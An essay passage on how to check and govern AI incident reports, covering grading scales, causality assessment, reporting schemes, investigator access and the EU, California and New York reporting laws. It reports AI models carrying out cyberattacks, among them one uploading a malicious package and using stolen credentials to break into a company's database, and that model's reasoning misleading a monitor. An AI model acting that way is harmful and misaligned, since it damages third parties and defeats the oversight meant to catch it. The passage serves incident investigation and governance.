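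Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, designed a reporting form that separates observations from suspected causes. Reporters describe what the system observably did in one field, where they are told to avoid causal explanations, and put suspected causes in another. They also mark whether the dates and the scale of the harm are known, estimated or unknown. The form has no field for motive, which seems sensible because hardly any reporter could know it.

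Astropulse's complaint about his sprites is easy to separate into event, alleged cause and motive. The event is that a model still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, which anyone with the model could check. The alleged cause is that Claude supplied too few high-resolution examples, which someone could check by counting the files. There is so far no comparable evidence to check for a motive.

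### Tracing the report to its origin

Drug safety centres often receive the same case several times, because the patient, the hospital and the manufacturer may each report it. The centres compare dates, ages, drugs and outcomes to find these duplicates, since otherwise one patient could be counted three times.

Checking whether news reports of a failure are independent means tracing each outlet's information back to someone who observed the event. When sources are anonymous, only the journalists may be able to say whether two outlets spoke to the same person.

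Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving a first report give it an ID, which the reporter uses for every update. This prevents a correction from looking like a second incident. It doesn't help if two users report the same failure separately, so somebody still has to look for matches. Tracing reports also can't reveal whether two witnesses compared their stories in private, unless somebody asks them.

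### Grading the source and the content

NATO's intelligence services give each piece of information a letter for its source and a number for its content:

| Source | Content |
| --- | --- |
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
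| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Separate grades for the source and the claim let an analyst record that a usually reliable source has said something improbable, or that a known liar has said something that fits the other evidence. For example, a stranger's post with a convincing log might rate F2, and a developer's denial without data might rate B6.

People find it hard to judge the two grades separately. Researchers who studied ratings from an American army exercise in the 1960s found that officers mostly gave matching grades, such as B with 2. More recently, the psychologist David Mandel and colleagues showed pairs of grades to professional intelligence analysts, 25 in one experiment and 27 in another, and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The more the two grades conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent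 each was when judging the same pair again. This is a serious problem for reports about AI, which often come from unknown users with good records.

Grade 1 on the scale requires confirmation by other sources but doesn't require those sources to be independent, so an analyst could have given that grade to a story like Curveball's. A single letter also can't record both that a developer knows exactly which model was running and that it has a stake in how people explain the failure.

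British police use a scale that deals with one of these problems. It grades the source as reliable, untested or not reliable, and its grades for the content record whether the source knows the information directly or heard it from someone else, so readers can tell a first-hand report from a second-hand one. For AI reports, an investigator could go further and grade each claim separately, using a rough probability instead of a word. A range such as "between 30% and 50%" is clearer than "possibly true", which two readers may understand differently.

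### Looking for evidence the source could not have shaped

An AI system's written reasoning can mislead both the people and the other AI systems that check its behaviour. Anthropic tested whether a new monitor that reads Claude's reasoning would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was real.

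Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI and the security company should have their own records of this, so the report could be checked against evidence that neither Claude nor Anthropic wrote.

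Anthropic also got a more independent reading of the evidence in the transcript by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool replies the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. They had the same training as the original, so they weren't fully independent of it, but its earlier reasoning couldn't influence them. An investigator can do the same with human reviewers by showing them the log before telling them the accusation.

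Preparing material for an outsider can also bring out new evidence. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. It was thorough by most standards, though outsiders might be more comfortable with the result if a different company's model had reread a sample.

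### Rerunning the case against a control

Anthropic also restarted the models partway through their transcripts and edited what they saw. When the edits made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, it acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. The edited reruns suggest that the two models had different reasons for their similar behaviour.

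A single good outcome is as weak a guide to a model's usual behaviour as a single bad one. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. In most reruns it continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 case as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what they would do to a real company.

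### How doctors judge whether a drug was the cause

Reruns and timing both bear on the cause, and medicine has a standard way to combine them. The World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala, Sweden, use a scale for judging whether a drug caused a patient's reaction. The last column below adapts it to a folder that disappeared while an agent was working:

| Grade | Evidence about a drug | Evidence about an agent |
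| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the reaction, it eases when the patient stops the drug, and it is either very specific or returns with the drug | The log shows the agent's delete command, nobody else had access, losses stop without the agent, and reruns delete the folder again |
| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the reaction eases without the drug | The same, but nobody has rerun the task |
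| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could explain the reaction | The agent was active, but so was a clean-up program |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible causes | A backup suggests the folder was gone before the agent started |

The scale has two further grades, one for cases that need more data and one for cases that nobody will ever be able to judge.

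Explicit criteria help people agree. In 1981 the pharmacologist Claudio Naranjo and colleagues had two doctors and four pharmacists judge 63 suspected drug reactions. Using only general definitions of words like "probable", pairs of them agreed in 38% to 63% of cases. When they scored a fixed list of questions about timing, other causes and so on, agreement rose to between 83% and 92%. This scale was different from the WHO's, and agreement doesn't show that the judgements were correct. The Uppsala centre warns that grading cases can reduce disagreement but can't prove a connection or turn uncertainty into certainty.

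Repeating the suspected cause to see whether the problem returns is safer with AI than in medicine. Giving a patient another dose of a drug that may have poisoned them is often too dangerous, but rerunning an agent on a copy of the files harms nobody. However, a model may change between the failure and the test, while a drug stays the same chemical. Doctors also know a good deal about which reactions a type of drug tends to cause, and nobody has comparable knowledge of which failures a type of training tends to cause.

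### Publishing what remains unknown

Anthropic's assessment is a fairly good example of the last step. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis, admitted that it had found no definitive cause in the model's training, and said that it had not studied the fourth incident as closely as the others.

A published finding should give a separate result for each claim, with the evidence for it and what further evidence would change it. It is useful to allow "unassessable" as a result. Otherwise, an investigator who can't confirm a user's story because a log was deleted may feel obliged to reject it, which would make the user look like a liar.

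### Confidential reports and separate investigators

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington, DC, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after making the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The American aviation regulator opened a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so the space agency NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA's analysts may phone the person who filed a report for details before they remove the name. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days normally avoids a penalty, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. The scheme has received well over a million reports and has issued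 many warnings based on them.

NASA doesn't corroborate the aviation incident reports in its database, and it warns users that they are unverified. The scheme was designed so that fewer incidents go unreported, and it leaves the checking to others. An AI version could do the same, but the promise of leniency for people who report would be harder to copy. The aviation regulator can make that promise because it also issues the penalties. An engineer at an AI company mostly fears their employer, not a regulator, and a user with a faulty agent has no licence to lose, so there is no penalty to waive.

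The United States has a separate body to investigate transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which became fully independent of the transport department in 1975. It can demand evidence but can't make rules or fine anyone, which leaves it free to criticise the regulator. After a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida in 1996, the NTSB listed the regulator's failure to require smoke detectors in certain cargo holds among the causes.

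The NTSB depends on companies for expertise and lets manufacturers and airlines take part in its inquiries. After American Airlines Flight 587 crashed, Airbus blamed the airline's pilot training and the airline blamed Airbus's rudder controls. The NTSB found that both the training and the controls had contributed. An inquiry run by either company would probably have found only one of these factors.

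Such a body would find AI failures harder to investigate than air crashes. Wreckage stays at the crash site, often in public view, but the evidence about an AI failure is on the developer's servers, and the developer can withdraw the model. Crashes of large airliners are also rare enough for a small agency to investigate each one, whereas AI agents fail every day, so the agency would have to choose its cases.

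### Proposals for AI incidents

Sidhu and colleagues set out five principles for incident reports: they should come in stages, ask at first only for what a reporter can reasonably know, mark uncertain answers, use precise questions, and be in a format computers can analyse. Monitoring alone can't replace such reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Yet they found an explicit reporting channel in the published safety frameworks of only six of the 11 developers they examined. Their own form also has a weakness here, since it starts by asking for the reporter's full name and has no anonymous option.

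*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to decide what to report when someone attacks an AI agent. It calls for records of what the agent was allowed to do as well as what it did, and of whose identity it used for each action. If an agent deleted files with an administrator's password, for example, an investigator needs to know whether anyone meant it to have that password.

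Pustozerova and colleagues consider how people could abuse incident reporting. An attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that leaves no trace in the required fields. A competitor could cause an incident to make the victim disclose confidential details. If a company uses an agent to write its reports, an attacker could compromise that agent. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses, and suggest different versions for the public, researchers and courts.

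Under one proposal, the standard reports would use broad categories rather than free text, which might identify people. Sidhu and colleagues' form instead includes a written description. Categories protect privacy better and are easier to count, but they can't capture kinds of failure that nobody anticipated when drawing up the list. Keeping the description private and publishing only the categories would largely address both concerns.

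Outsiders who test a model for flaws may break the company's terms of use. In 2025 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard flaw report, company programmes that accept these reports and legally protect people who test in good faith, and a shared system for passing the reports on. Sharing matters because several companies' models may have the same flaw, so a report to only one company can leave the others' customers exposed. An open invitation also attracts bad reports, as the curl project found, but a standard form with steps to reproduce the flaw would make these quicker to reject.

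The most demanding proposal is METR's, from July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly violates its users' or developers' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst. It had already documented 44 such incidents at major developers. Its list of the access that investigators need includes:

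- running every model involved, so that they can try to reproduce the behaviour
- complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incidents happened
- interviews with staff
- searches of the training data, for instance to count how often similar behaviour occurred in training.

Ideally, investigators could also have a model retrained without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

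METR has never publicly reported having all of this in one inquiry, but the terms of its inquiries have improved. At OpenAI it had six days and could not run the main model. According to METR (2026), it looked mostly at the period from 7 to 13 July. Its extendable eight-week agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. METR's *Updates* also lists a separate three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood found several new weaknesses. Before an incident happens, tests like this help show how far an investigator can trust the logs. All of these arrangements depend on the developer's consent.

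### What the law requires

Three laws require some developers to report failures whether they want to or not:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Deadline | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
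| Who receives the report | Usually a national authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| In force | Since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The EU's reporting duty covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. It also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU (amended Act, marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). It doesn't cover near misses. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it also doesn't cover a hacked agent unless the hack leads to one of these harms.

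California's definition is narrower in most respects. It covers deaths or injuries from a stolen model or from loss of control, and harm from a risk the law classes as catastrophic. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York adopted the same definition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether a similar attack would count in either state depends mainly on the deception clause, and lawyers could disagree about whether it applies. None of the three laws would cover most of the complaints users made about Claude in November.

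California's office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public, but no official has to verify what a developer files. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official can tell from this whether the account makes sense, but not whether it is true. A large developer that files a false report risks a fine of up to \$1 million, but only if someone discovers that the report is false.

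The public will see even less. The California Office of Emergency Services must send the state legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. These reports will combine the incidents and remove names, so nobody can use them to check a particular company's account.

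European authorities have stronger powers: they can demand documents and data, and must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. But Article 73 leaves the investigation to the provider. The European Commission published draft guidance and a draft form for these reports before the reporting duty took effect. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers would use the form to give the likely cause at first and the definite cause in the final report, which at least gives them time to investigate.

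EU rules will require companies to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but this year the EU postponed that requirement to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, a provider may have to report an incident without having been required to keep the records needed to check the report.

### Acting on a report that is probably false

People often have to decide what to do before anyone has finished checking. In the million-user example, a report that an agent had secretly deleted work was 1/3 likely to be true. Whether that is enough depends on the action. The units below could be thousands of dollars:

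| Action | If the report is true | If it is false | Worthwhile above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back up the files and restrict the agent | Costs 1, averts a loss of 20 | Costs 1 | 5% |
| Report the failure privately to the developer | Gains 4 | Costs 1 | 20% |
| Accuse the developer publicly | Gains 1 | Costs 9 | 90% |

For a precaution that costs the same whether or not the report is true, the threshold is that cost divided by the loss the precaution averts, or 1 ÷ 20. For each of the other two actions, the threshold is the loss from being wrong divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from being right. These thresholds are 1 ÷ 5 and 9 ÷ 10.

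If the report has a 1/3 chance of being true, a user should make the backup and write to the developer. The backup saves 6.7 on average and costs 1. A public accusation would lose 5.7 on average, because the user would be wrong two times in three. A user can consistently restrict an agent because of a report and still refuse to repeat it as fact.

The thresholds also determine how much checking each decision needs. To raise the probability that the report is true from 1/3 to 90%, the user needs new evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 18. A server log might provide that, but evidence from a second AI model with a ratio of 2 would not. Before dropping the precaution, the user should have evidence that is at least 9.5 times as likely if the report is false as if it is true. If the failure is supposed to occur in 2% of runs, about 112 runs without a failure would provide that evidence.

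These figures are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones. Kozloski might say that the gain from a public accusation is much more than 1 if it warns thousands of other customers. If the gain were 9, the threshold would drop to 50%, which the report would still not meet. The calculation should also include the developer's losses, which an angry user may leave out.

### The costs of strict checking

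Failures can continue while a report is being checked. Suppose there is a 1/3 chance that the report is true, and that if it is, the agent destroys work worth 1 unit a day. Waiting then loses an average of 1/3 of a unit a day, so after three days the expected loss equals the 1 unit lost by taking the precaution. It makes sense to take the precaution first and check afterwards.

Publishing early can also lead to mistakes. Anthropic says it made its mistaken claim about Claude's beliefs partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It could have reported the break-ins in July just as quickly and left the explanation open. Sidhu and colleagues recommend reporting in stages, which makes this easier because the first report only needs to describe the event.

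Strict standards can also discourage people from reporting. In 2008 an 18-year-old woman in Lynnwood, Washington, told police that a stranger had raped her at knifepoint. Detectives noticed inconsistencies in her story and pressed her until she took it back, and the authorities then charged her with false reporting. About two and a half years later, police in Colorado arrested a serial rapist and found his photographs of her. He had attacked other women in the meantime. Reporting a software fault is far easier than reporting a rape, but anyone who has read how strangers ridiculed Keeper might hesitate to post their own logs.

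Suppose a reporting site in the million-user example accepts only complete transcripts from people who give their real names. False reports fall from 10 to 2, but true ones also fall from 5 to 2, because some affected users have private material in their transcripts and others don't know how to export them. The chance that a given report is true rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but the site receives reports of only two of the 10 failures, down from five.

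Sidhu and colleagues note that there has been little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report failures. Strict rules are therefore likely to discourage ordinary customers, as well as employees who could lose their jobs. A site can avoid losing many of these reports by accepting every report privately and being strict only about what it publishes as confirmed. Staff would then have 15 reports to sort instead of four, but they could trace and grade all 15 with little effort and save the reruns for the few that would matter most if true.
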